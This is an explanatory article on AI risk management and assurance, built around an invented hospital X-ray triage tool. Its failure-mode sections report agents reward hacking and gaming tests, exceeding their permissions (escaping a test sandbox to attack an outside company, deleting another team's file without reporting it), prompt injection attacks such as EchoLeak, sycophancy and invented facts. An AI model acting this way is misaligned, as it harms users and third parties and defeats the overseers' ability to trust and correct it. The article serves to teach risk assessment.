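# Risk management and assurance for AI systems in practice

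## What do risk management and assurance mean for an AI system?

Risk management means systematically finding out how a system could hurt people, judging how likely and how bad that would be, and changing the system or its use until the danger is low enough to accept. Assurance means giving other people good reason to believe that the danger is that low. Aircraft makers, medical device companies and banks have long practised both. Both are difficult to apply to AI because developers usually cannot write down in full what the system should do, so nobody has a complete description to check it against. This problem is much milder in most older machinery.

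### The vocabulary

Most of the terms used in risk management and assurance come from product safety. Many standards take them from *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft standards. A kettle can illustrate what the terms mean.

Harm is injury or damage, such as a scald. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a litre of boiling water in a kettle. The water hurts nobody in an empty kitchen, but a hazardous situation begins when someone is exposed to it, for example when a toddler wanders in and can reach the kettle's cord. The child pulling the cord is the event that turns exposure into harm.

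Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the harmful event happens, and how likely people are to avoid or limit the harm. For example, a parent standing close enough to catch a falling kettle makes the harm easier to avoid, but doesn't change how often people are exposed or how often the kettle falls.

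A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a shorter cord or a locking lid on a kettle. The risk that remains after controls are in place is called residual risk. It is never zero, since even a kettle with both controls still has to boil water. For this reason, ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they recommend the name "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because buyers may take "safety" as a promise that there is no risk. Tolerable risk depends on society's current values, so the same kettle can be considered safe at one time and unsafe at another.

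AI systems need a wider definition of harm than the one in Guide 51, which covers health, property and the environment. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management*, which iTeh Standards distributes, adds interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy. It was still a draft in September 2026, when DIN, the German standards body, published it as *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Interference with a right counts as harm even if it causes no further damage. For example, someone who opens another person's records without consent has interfered with that person's privacy, even if nothing else comes of it.

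### An invented example: the X-ray tool

The hospital tool in this example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A company, the provider, develops the software and sells it under its own name. A hospital, the deployer, uses it. The hospital takes 300 chest X-rays a day, spread evenly over day and night. Its radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, used to read them in order of arrival, with a backlog of about four hours. The software scores each new image on how likely it is to show an emergency, such as a collapsed lung, and moves every image that scores above a threshold to the front of the queue. It does not diagnose, and a radiologist still reads every image.

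A system's intended purpose is the use, context and conditions that its provider specifies for it. Here, the purpose is to reorder the reading queue for adult patients, using images from the hospital's fixed X-ray machines.

On a typical day, 10 of the 300 images show an emergency. The tool flags 30 images, including 9 of the 10 emergencies; the other 21 flags are false alarms. Those nine patients have their images read hours sooner, but the tenth is worse off than she would have been without the tool. During her four-hour wait, about five flagged images arrive after hers and are read first, which adds about 20 minutes at four minutes per image.

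She is the most obvious person the tool can hurt, but there are others. Patients with urgent conditions that the tool does not look for also wait longer when false alarms move ahead of them in the queue. Some patients are too ill to leave their beds, so staff image them with a portable machine. Those images are outside the tool's intended purpose but may well enter the same queue. If the tool misses cases more often in women or in one ethnic group, the harm includes discrimination.

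The chain from hazard to harm is less obvious here than with the kettle, because a place in a queue injures nobody directly. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, describes wrong information as a link in a chain of causes that can end in a hazard, and reports that companies therefore use narrower working definitions. One of these treats the device's outward behaviour as the hazard. Under that definition, the hazard is the low place the tool gives an urgent image in the queue. The hazardous situation is a patient waiting with a collapsed lung that nobody who could treat her knows about, and the harm is whatever happens to her before somebody looks at the image. An error inside the software is a cause of the hazard.

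### The risk management cycle

The provider first defines the scope by writing down who will use the tool, on which patients and for what, and then how people will predictably misuse it. For example, radiologists on a busy night may come to treat unflagged images as normal and leave them until morning. The provider never intended this, but a warning in the manual is not enough to address the risk. Such misuse follows from ordinary human behaviour, and ISO/IEC include it in the analysis as foreseeable misuse.

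Next, the provider looks for hazards over the product's whole life, from installation through updates to removal, and estimates the risk from each. For example, the tool misses one emergency a day (the tenth patient), or 365 a year. If waiting an extra 20 minutes causes a serious injury in one in a thousand of these cases, that is about one serious injury every three years.

Before seeing the answer, the provider should have set a criterion for how many serious injuries are too many. If the criterion was no more than one in five years, the tool fails it and the provider has to reduce the risk.

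Lowering the threshold may not reduce the overall risk. Suppose the tool then flags 60 images a day and misses an emergency every second day, half as often as before. Twice as many images now overtake each missed patient, so she waits 40 extra minutes. If the danger grows in proportion to the delay, each miss is twice as dangerous and the total risk is unchanged. Every other patient without a flag also waits longer. ISO/IEC warn about controls that reduce one risk and create another, and such controls are common in queues. Adding a second radiologist at busy hours, a control outside the software, might work better. If the backlog shrinks to one hour at the original threshold, only one or two flagged images overtake the missed patient, the added delay falls to about five minutes, and the estimate drops to roughly one injury in eleven years.

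The provider then judges the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for all of them together, because risks that are each tolerable can add up to one that is not. Monitoring begins after release. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machines, the new images may differ from those the developers used to build the tool. Such a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift, and it can invalidate the risk estimate even when the software hasn't changed. The cycle then begins again. The criterion also needs review, since a level of risk that was reasonable when nothing better existed may no longer be reasonable once an affordable improvement appears.

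### Risk to people and risk to the organisation

Patients suffer the injuries in that calculation, but a hospital's risk register, the list of threats its managers review, may record the same event as a lawsuit or bad publicity. The risks to the patient and the hospital often rise and fall together, and a shorter backlog lowers both. But buying more liability insurance lowers the hospital's risk without reducing the patient's.

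"Risk" can refer to an organisation's own objectives or to harm to people outside it. In ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, risk means the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider that definition less relevant to advanced AI, where the danger extends beyond the developer to society, and they build on the Guide 51 definition. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), reports that existing international work on AI standards also tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that managing those risks differs fundamentally from addressing risks to individuals.

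Other frameworks mix the two. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, lists individuals, communities, organisations, society and the environment together as those who can suffer harm. The list itself is fine, and an organisation has good reason to manage its own exposure, but problems arise when someone adds up the harms to different parties or treats a control that protects one party as if it protected another. For each entry in a risk register, it helps to ask who would be hurt if the event happened and whether the proposed control would do anything for them.

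### What assurance adds

Even if the provider has done all of this well, the hospital still has to decide whether to believe that it has. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary for the field, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. In practice, the word also covers producing those grounds through evidence and argument.

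A claim in this sense is a true-or-false statement about a defined property, with limits on its value and on the uncertainty, for a stated period and under stated conditions. An example is "On adult images from the fixed machines, the present version flags at least 85% of emergencies, with 95% confidence, until the next update." "The tool is accurate" does not qualify because it gives no limits, period or conditions.

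The evidence then has to support that claim. On its first day the tool caught 9 of 10 emergencies, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100% (a 95% confidence interval). If a larger test found 900 of 1,000 emergency images, the rate would still be 90%, but the interval would narrow to between 88% and 92%. The larger test would not by itself make any patient safer, but it would give the hospital a better basis for trusting the result. This is the difference between risk management, which lowers the risk, and assurance, which justifies confidence that the risk is low. If the evidence does not support the claim, the assurance work fails and the provider has more risk to reduce. For systems that could do serious harm, engineers often set out the claim, argument and evidence in a single structured document called a safety case.

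ISO/IEC/IEEE split the confidence into two parts, both of which presuppose a specification. Verification is checking that the system as built meets its specification, and validation is checking, with the people and conditions of actual use, that the system as specified meets real needs.

### Learned behaviour and the missing specification

A programmer writes the rules of ordinary software, but a learned model starts as a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs match a collection of examples. For the X-ray tool, the examples are several hundred thousand old images, each with a radiologist's verdict. The software learns what a collapsed lung looks like from these images, not from a programmer's description, and the developers cannot simply read the pattern off the numbers afterwards. Touzet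 and colleagues describe current advanced models as "grown" from data and computing power, and note that developers lack a complete blueprint of the models' internal logic.

In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) ask of learned models, "what does one validate or verify against?" Verification compares the actual system with its specification, which traditionally gives either the output for each input or the rules by which the program must compute. For a learned model, the nearest thing to a specification is the choice of training data plus the measure of success that the training procedure optimises.

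An infusion pump feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. Its specification can give a permitted error for every setting, and engineers can test the settings and inspect the code that links them. By contrast, telling an AI system to "flag every collapsed lung" does not define which arrangements of grey pixels are collapsed lungs. Engineers can only check the system against more images that radiologists have assessed, and radiologists sometimes disagree.

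Any such collection is finite, so it cannot cover the unlimited variety of patients and machines. Kroll and Berzins conclude that performance in real use is necessarily lower than the laboratory estimate. "Necessarily" is probably too strong, since a system could perform better at a hospital with easy cases than on a hard test set, but it is prudent to start by assuming that performance will be lower.

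AI systems differ from ordinary software partly in degree. Specifications of large conventional programs also have gaps, and parts of an AI system can be specified exactly. The provider can require a score within 60 seconds and test for it. It can also put limits around the model, an approach Kroll and Berzins discuss. If anything the model does within those limits is safe, nobody needs to predict exactly what it will do. One such limit is a rule that no image waits more than four hours, whatever its score, and a few lines of ordinary code can move an overdue image to the front of the queue. But a limit works only if its assumptions hold. This one assumes that enough radiologists are on shift to read the images, and that four hours is soon enough for a collapsed lung, which for some patients it will not be.

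General-purpose models pose a more basic problem because the cycle starts from an intended purpose, and they have no single one. These are the models behind chat assistants, which can summarise a medical record, draft a contract or write software. Without an intended purpose, the provider cannot list the users or the people exposed, and has no particular setting in which to judge whether a risk is tolerable. Part of the problem goes away when a company builds a specific product on such a model, such as a program that drafts discharge letters for the hospital, because that product has an intended purpose and its provider can run the cycle on it. But that provider must then answer for the behaviour of a component that another company trained for no particular use, on data the provider has probably never seen.

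## How do AI systems fail, and whom does it harm?

The X-ray tool misses one emergency in ten even when it works as its provider expects. It can also perform much worse, usually without an error message, because the model returns a score for any image it receives. A failure mode is a particular way a system or one of its parts can go wrong. People who cannot inspect a model can still recognise the common failure modes if they know what causes them and how they show up in daily use.

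### Models that predict

A predictive model applies patterns from past data to new cases, so it depends on the new cases resembling the old ones. Distribution shift is a change that makes them less alike. It can be sudden or slow, and engineers call the slow kind drift. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In spring 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations and admitted many Covid patients, who often have the fever and fast breathing that also accompany sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of those patients may have had sepsis, so the increase doesn't prove that the model got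 worse, but it was a good reason to check. Anyone can keep such a count. If an X-ray tool normally flags 10% of images and flags 17% in the month after the hospital buys a new machine, someone should find out why. For slow drift, it is better to compare each month with the launch period than with the month before.

A model can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons, because training rewards any cue that predicts the answer in the training data. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung in its data were already being treated with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers measured how often the model scored an image with a collapsed lung above an image without one, where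 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one, who are the patients a queue-sorting tool is meant to find. A buyer can ask for results on untreated patients alone, and has reason to be suspicious of a provider that has only the overall figure.

A model is poorly calibrated when its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the images it rates as 80% likely to show an emergency will show one. Training tends to keep raising a model's confidence even after it classifies its training examples correctly. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found an average gap of about 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in one image classifier. Dividing the model's raw scores by a single constant, chosen on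 separate data, cut the gap to about one point.

Calibration can also fail when a model is used where the condition is rarer. The X-ray tool flags 90% of emergencies and about 7% of other images. In a test set where half the images are emergencies, about 93% of its flags are correct. At the hospital, where 10 images in 300 are emergencies, only about 30% of its flags are correct. This does little harm while the tool only sorts a queue, but it becomes dangerous once a doctor reads the score as the patient's chance of having a collapsed lung. To check, staff can collect a hundred cases with similar scores and count how many turned out to be emergencies.

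An average can also hide unequal error rates between groups. Suppose 600 of 1,000 emergencies are in men and 400 in women, and the tool catches 570 and 330 of them. It catches 90% overall, but misses 5% of the men and 17.5% of the women. Common causes include a shortage of training examples from one group and a badly chosen target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that selected American patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for illness, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

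A non-specialist can ask for the miss rate in each group and the number of cases it is based on. Deciding what to do about a difference is harder. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that if a condition is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect score cannot both be well calibrated in each group and balance its errors between them. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters more for the use in question.

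In a feedback loop, a model's output changes the data that people later use to train or judge it. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested similar drug use in both groups. Officers record more crime where they patrol, so the next round of data would seem to confirm the prediction. The X-ray tool could produce a similar loop. If tired radiologists skim the unflagged images and overlook an emergency, that image enters the next training set as "normal", and the next version learns to miss others like it. It helps to ask who supplied the verdicts in each new training set, and whether anyone rechecks a random sample of unflagged images without seeing the scores.

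### Models that write

Language models, the technology behind chat assistants, write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. They learn the form of a legal citation from thousands of examples, but a particular case may appear in their training data once or never, so they can produce a false citation in the correct form. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" make this worse by rewarding guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. One declined to answer 1% of them, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The first scores slightly higher on accuracy, the usual measure, although it gave false answers almost three times as often.

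Declining to answer also has drawbacks. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions when unsure, while OpenAI's answered more questions but made up more information, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. A hospital might well prefer the refusals, but staff will stop using an assistant that rarely answers.

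In the best-known legal case, a New York judge in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Asking the same system again is therefore a poor check. Invented facts often come with precise details, such as a page number or a date, so the practical test is to look for the source elsewhere.

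Language models also tend to agree with users who are wrong. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) responded to models' correct answers by expressing doubt and asking whether the model was sure. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Newer models still have the problem to some degree. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, lists a sycophancy rate of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A user can test for sycophancy by asking the same question in two fresh conversations, hinting at opposite answers. If the model agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence that the user is right. This matters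 more because people tend to trust AI output too much.

### Agents with hidden instructions and broad permissions

An AI agent uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as reading email, editing files or running programs. A mistake that would only have produced a bad sentence in a chat can lead an agent to delete a database.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email. This can work because the model receives the user's instructions and the material as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish real instructions from text that only looks like them. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant send out internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft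 rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it and reported that no customers were affected.

Most attacks on agents fail, but attackers can keep trying. In a month-long public contest that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to push 22 models into 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 at that rate would have an even chance of at least one success. In a similar contest in November 2026, Gray Swan recorded success rates between 0.3% and 11.4% per attempt, depending on the model. Success rates are much higher over repeated attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 94.3% for prompt injection against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, apparently the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts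 worked.

A common sign that an agent has been hijacked is that it does something unrelated to its task just after opening outside material, such as writing to an address nobody mentioned. The damage it can do depends on its permissions. An agent that drafts discharge letters needs to read one patient's record. If the hospital gives it a doctor's full account because that is quicker to set up, anyone who hijacks it can read every record. A manager can check for excessive permissions by comparing what the agent's account can do with what its job requires.

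The October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows why such a list matters. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the exchange's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer about a fake job, interviewed him several times and gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers, and took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

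People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element. He says the other steps were old techniques, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and that "none of it required a model".

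Segal's account fits the published sequence better, since Zhao's remark is general and doesn't identify a step that attackers could have taken only with AI. But Binance's own adoption of AI may have contributed to the theft through an ordinary failure of access control. Its co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some permissions during its AI push that year and would now restrict staff to what their jobs require, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). She thought the broad access might have played a part, but the final technical cause was still unknown at the end of November, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026).

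### Agents that cheat and keep quiet

Developers train agents by rewarding results that pass a check. Passing the check usually requires doing the job, but when it doesn't, an agent may pass the check without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding agent can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

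Gray Swan measures how often agents running on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Between them, Faisal lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models at 8.0% to 19.5%, four models with downloadable weights at 16.6% to 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Small differences in this ranking mean little, since the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

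Telling an agent not to cheat can reduce cheating but does not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and an added prompt increased cheating in four models. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own infrastructure, which a control aimed only at web searches would have missed.

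The results depend heavily on how hard researchers look. NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same family of tasks. It counted all logs and examined other models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. NIST also cautioned that its numbers reflect what its detection tool found and are not an absolute measure of any model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, because the AI monitor reading the agents' records can miss cases. All the models in its study tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

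Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

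To find out why, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the text around it. With the "accepted" label alone, 96% of agents copied the cheat, but only 68% did when Vaid added a line stating that auditors had later overturned the decision. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The label evidently works as permission, and the visible code also gives the agent a method it might not have found by itself. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, compared with 20% when it carried no label.

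In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of contagion than the label experiments, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. About four fifths of all agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The same model cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so not cheating in one setting does not guarantee the same in another.

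The design suggests a check that needs no programming. A user can occasionally give the agent a task it cannot complete honestly, such as summarising a document missing from the folder, and see whether it reports success.

Cheating agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during routine testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In another incident, researchers could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

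An agent may also finish a task without disclosing a problem. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and ended without filing a report. Training can encourage this if graders see only the final message and prefer a clean report of success to an honest account of what went wrong.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, collects real cases. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A supervisor can therefore check the agent's log for errors, retries and deletions that are missing from its closing summary.

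### Who is harmed

The same failure can cause different harms depending on where it happens. Physical harm usually results from a delay or a wrong decision, as when the X-ray tool puts a patient with a collapsed lung behind less urgent cases. Financial harm ranges from an hour spent restoring files to the Binance theft. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, which shifts the cost to the company but doesn't reduce it.

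People may not know that an AI system has discriminated against them. A Black patient whom the software in Obermeyer's study passed over would not have known that a white patient with the same illnesses had been offered extra help. Patients may also never learn of privacy harms, such as a stranger reading their records.

Psychological harm is a particular concern with systems that people talk to every day. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too agreeable. The company found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users in a mental health crisis may be least able to notice that the model is only agreeing with them.

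Systemic harm arises when many organisations depend on the same product. Alerts rose at the 24 hospitals in the sepsis study during the same few weeks. Doctors at different hospitals are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day, but copies of a model share weaknesses, so hospitals that could normally help each other may all be in trouble at once.

In many of these cases the injured person wasn't the user, and often didn't know that an AI system was involved.

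### What catalogues and incident counts can show

A hazard analysis can start from an existing list of harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at MIT, gathered 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks and has grown since. It sorts them into seven domains, such as discrimination, privacy and misinformation. It also sorts them by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. The repository is useful for finding gaps in an analysis, but it records what people have written about, so a risk that appears in thirty documents is not necessarily more likely than one that appears in two.

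OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software weaknesses, focuses more narrowly on security. The 2025 edition of its list for language model applications puts prompt injection first and includes excessive agency, its term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. For 2026 it added a list for agents, whose first entry is attackers redirecting an agent's goals. A hospital could use these lists to review the agent that drafts its discharge letters, but they would be little help with an X-ray tool that misses more emergencies in women, because that failure is not a security weakness.

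The AI Incident Database gathers its cases largely from news reports, so it favours those that journalists find interesting. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* draws on public posts by users, many of them programmers, and lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. Nobody has verified the events themselves. An AI classifier sorted the reports and rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 cases) as severe.

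The accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the collection as over three thousand examples of reward hacking, but the site's classifier applies that label to only 217 reports, or 6.0%. Using the essay's figure as a count of cheating would therefore overstate the amount of cheating many times over. The most common specific label is overeagerness, at 43.4%.

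A well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen and often shows how, which is enough to put the failure on a hazard list. A count of incidents can't show how often the failure happens, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how often the systems are used. If reports double in a year, agents may have become worse, twice as many people may be using them, or users may be more willing to complain. A supplier with no reported incidents may have a safe product, few customers, or customers who don't report problems.

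Some failures are much easier to notice than others. A user who loses a folder knows it at once, and destructive actions make up 17.2% of the reports. But when an agent cheats successfully, the user believes the work is done. Someone who reads an invented fact may never discover that it was false, and unequal error rates don't show in any single case. Incident collections therefore probably undercount these hard-to-notice failures the most, and a risk manager who ranks hazards by number of reports will place them too low.

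The hospital can use its own records to count the emergencies its X-ray tool misses, even if no one complains, because a radiologist reads every image. The tool handles 109,500 images a year, of which about 3,650 show emergencies. The count still won't include emergencies that the radiologists missed too.

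## How are hazards found before a system is used?

Incident collections cover only failures that people have already experienced and noticed. To find hazards before a system is used, a team goes through its design in a fixed order and asks at each point what could go wrong. Researchers who apply safety engineering to AI have mostly used two methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists how each step can fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team looks for unsafe decisions by anyone or anything that controls the system, including managers.

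The team needs people who know different parts of the work. For the X-ray tool, it should include at least an engineer from the provider, a radiologist and someone who runs the hospital's image network. The engineer may never have heard of the portable machines, and the radiologist may not know how images reach the tool.

### FMEA

An FMEA starts with a list of steps. The hospital's network sends the tool an image, the software checks that it is an adult chest X-ray from a fixed machine, the model scores it, the software reorders the queue, and a radiologist reads the image. For each step, the team writes down the failure modes, along with the effect, cause and any existing controls for each one. A step can fail by doing nothing, doing too little or doing too much. The checking step, for example, might accept every image, let a few unsuitable ones through, or refuse suitable ones.

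The team then gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is easy to get backwards, because a high score means that the existing controls are unlikely to catch the failure in time. Engineers multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. Two rows for the X-ray tool might look like this:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
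|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the image | A collapsed lung scores below the threshold | The patient waits behind flagged images and may die | Most collapsed lungs in the training data had a chest drain, and hers has none | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Check the image | The tool accepts an image from a portable machine | A very ill patient gets an unreliable score and may die | The network forwards every chest X-ray | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 |

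The first row scores 7 for detection because the tool gives no error message, and the radiologist who opens the image hours later is the first person who could notice the miss. The second scores 3 because the image carries a label naming the machine, and staff usually spot it.

The last step is to choose actions and score again. If the software rejects any image with a portable machine's label and alerts staff to read it separately, the occurrence score in the second row might fall from 6 to 2 and the product from 162 to 54. The first row is harder to improve because the provider would have to collect more images of untreated patients, retrain the model and test it on such patients alone.

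Multiplying the scores has a serious flaw, because a deadly fault and a minor one can get the same result. A faulty update that reversed the queue and sent emergencies to the back could kill someone (9), but it would be rare (2) and radiologists would notice it quickly (2), so the product is 36. A fault that lists some images twice wastes a few minutes of reading time (4), happens a little more often (3) and is a little harder to spot (3), so its product is also 36.

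The scores show only order, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. Quality Digest calls multiplying the scores invalid for this reason. The problem appears in a real worksheet in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), which scored the failures of a driverless factory vehicle. The work was funded by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. An attack on the vehicle's sensors had the maximum severity of 10 but a product of 160, so it ranked below a route-planning failure with a severity of 7 and a product of 168. The listed effects of the route-planning failure were poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys.

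The car industry, one of the heaviest users of FMEA, dropped the risk priority number, which multiplies the three scores, from its joint American and German handbook in 2019. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that the replacement is a table that assigns a priority to each combination of scores. Some customers still require the old number. A team with such customers can follow Accendo Reliability's advice to deal with every severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number, before ranking the rest.

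### STPA

An FMEA includes a hazard only if someone can name a step that fails. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for the method's four steps.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent. For the X-ray tool, one loss is that a patient dies or is injured because a radiologist read her image too late. Another is that women wait longer than equally ill men. The team then names the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. One hazard is that an emergency image stays unread for longer than the patient can safely wait. This includes delays caused by staff shortages as well as by the model's mistakes.

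In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show the feedback each controller receives. The hospital's management is at the top of its diagram. It decides how many radiologists work each shift and receives a monthly report on waiting times. The provider sets the tool's threshold and sends updates, but it hears about missed emergencies only if the hospital reports them. The tool orders the queue, and the radiologist reads whatever is at the front and phones the ward if she finds an emergency. The diagram already shows a gap, because no arrow carries the radiologist's findings back to the provider.

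The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. Thomas (2013) lists four types of unsafe control action, which the table applies to one action by the tool and one by management.

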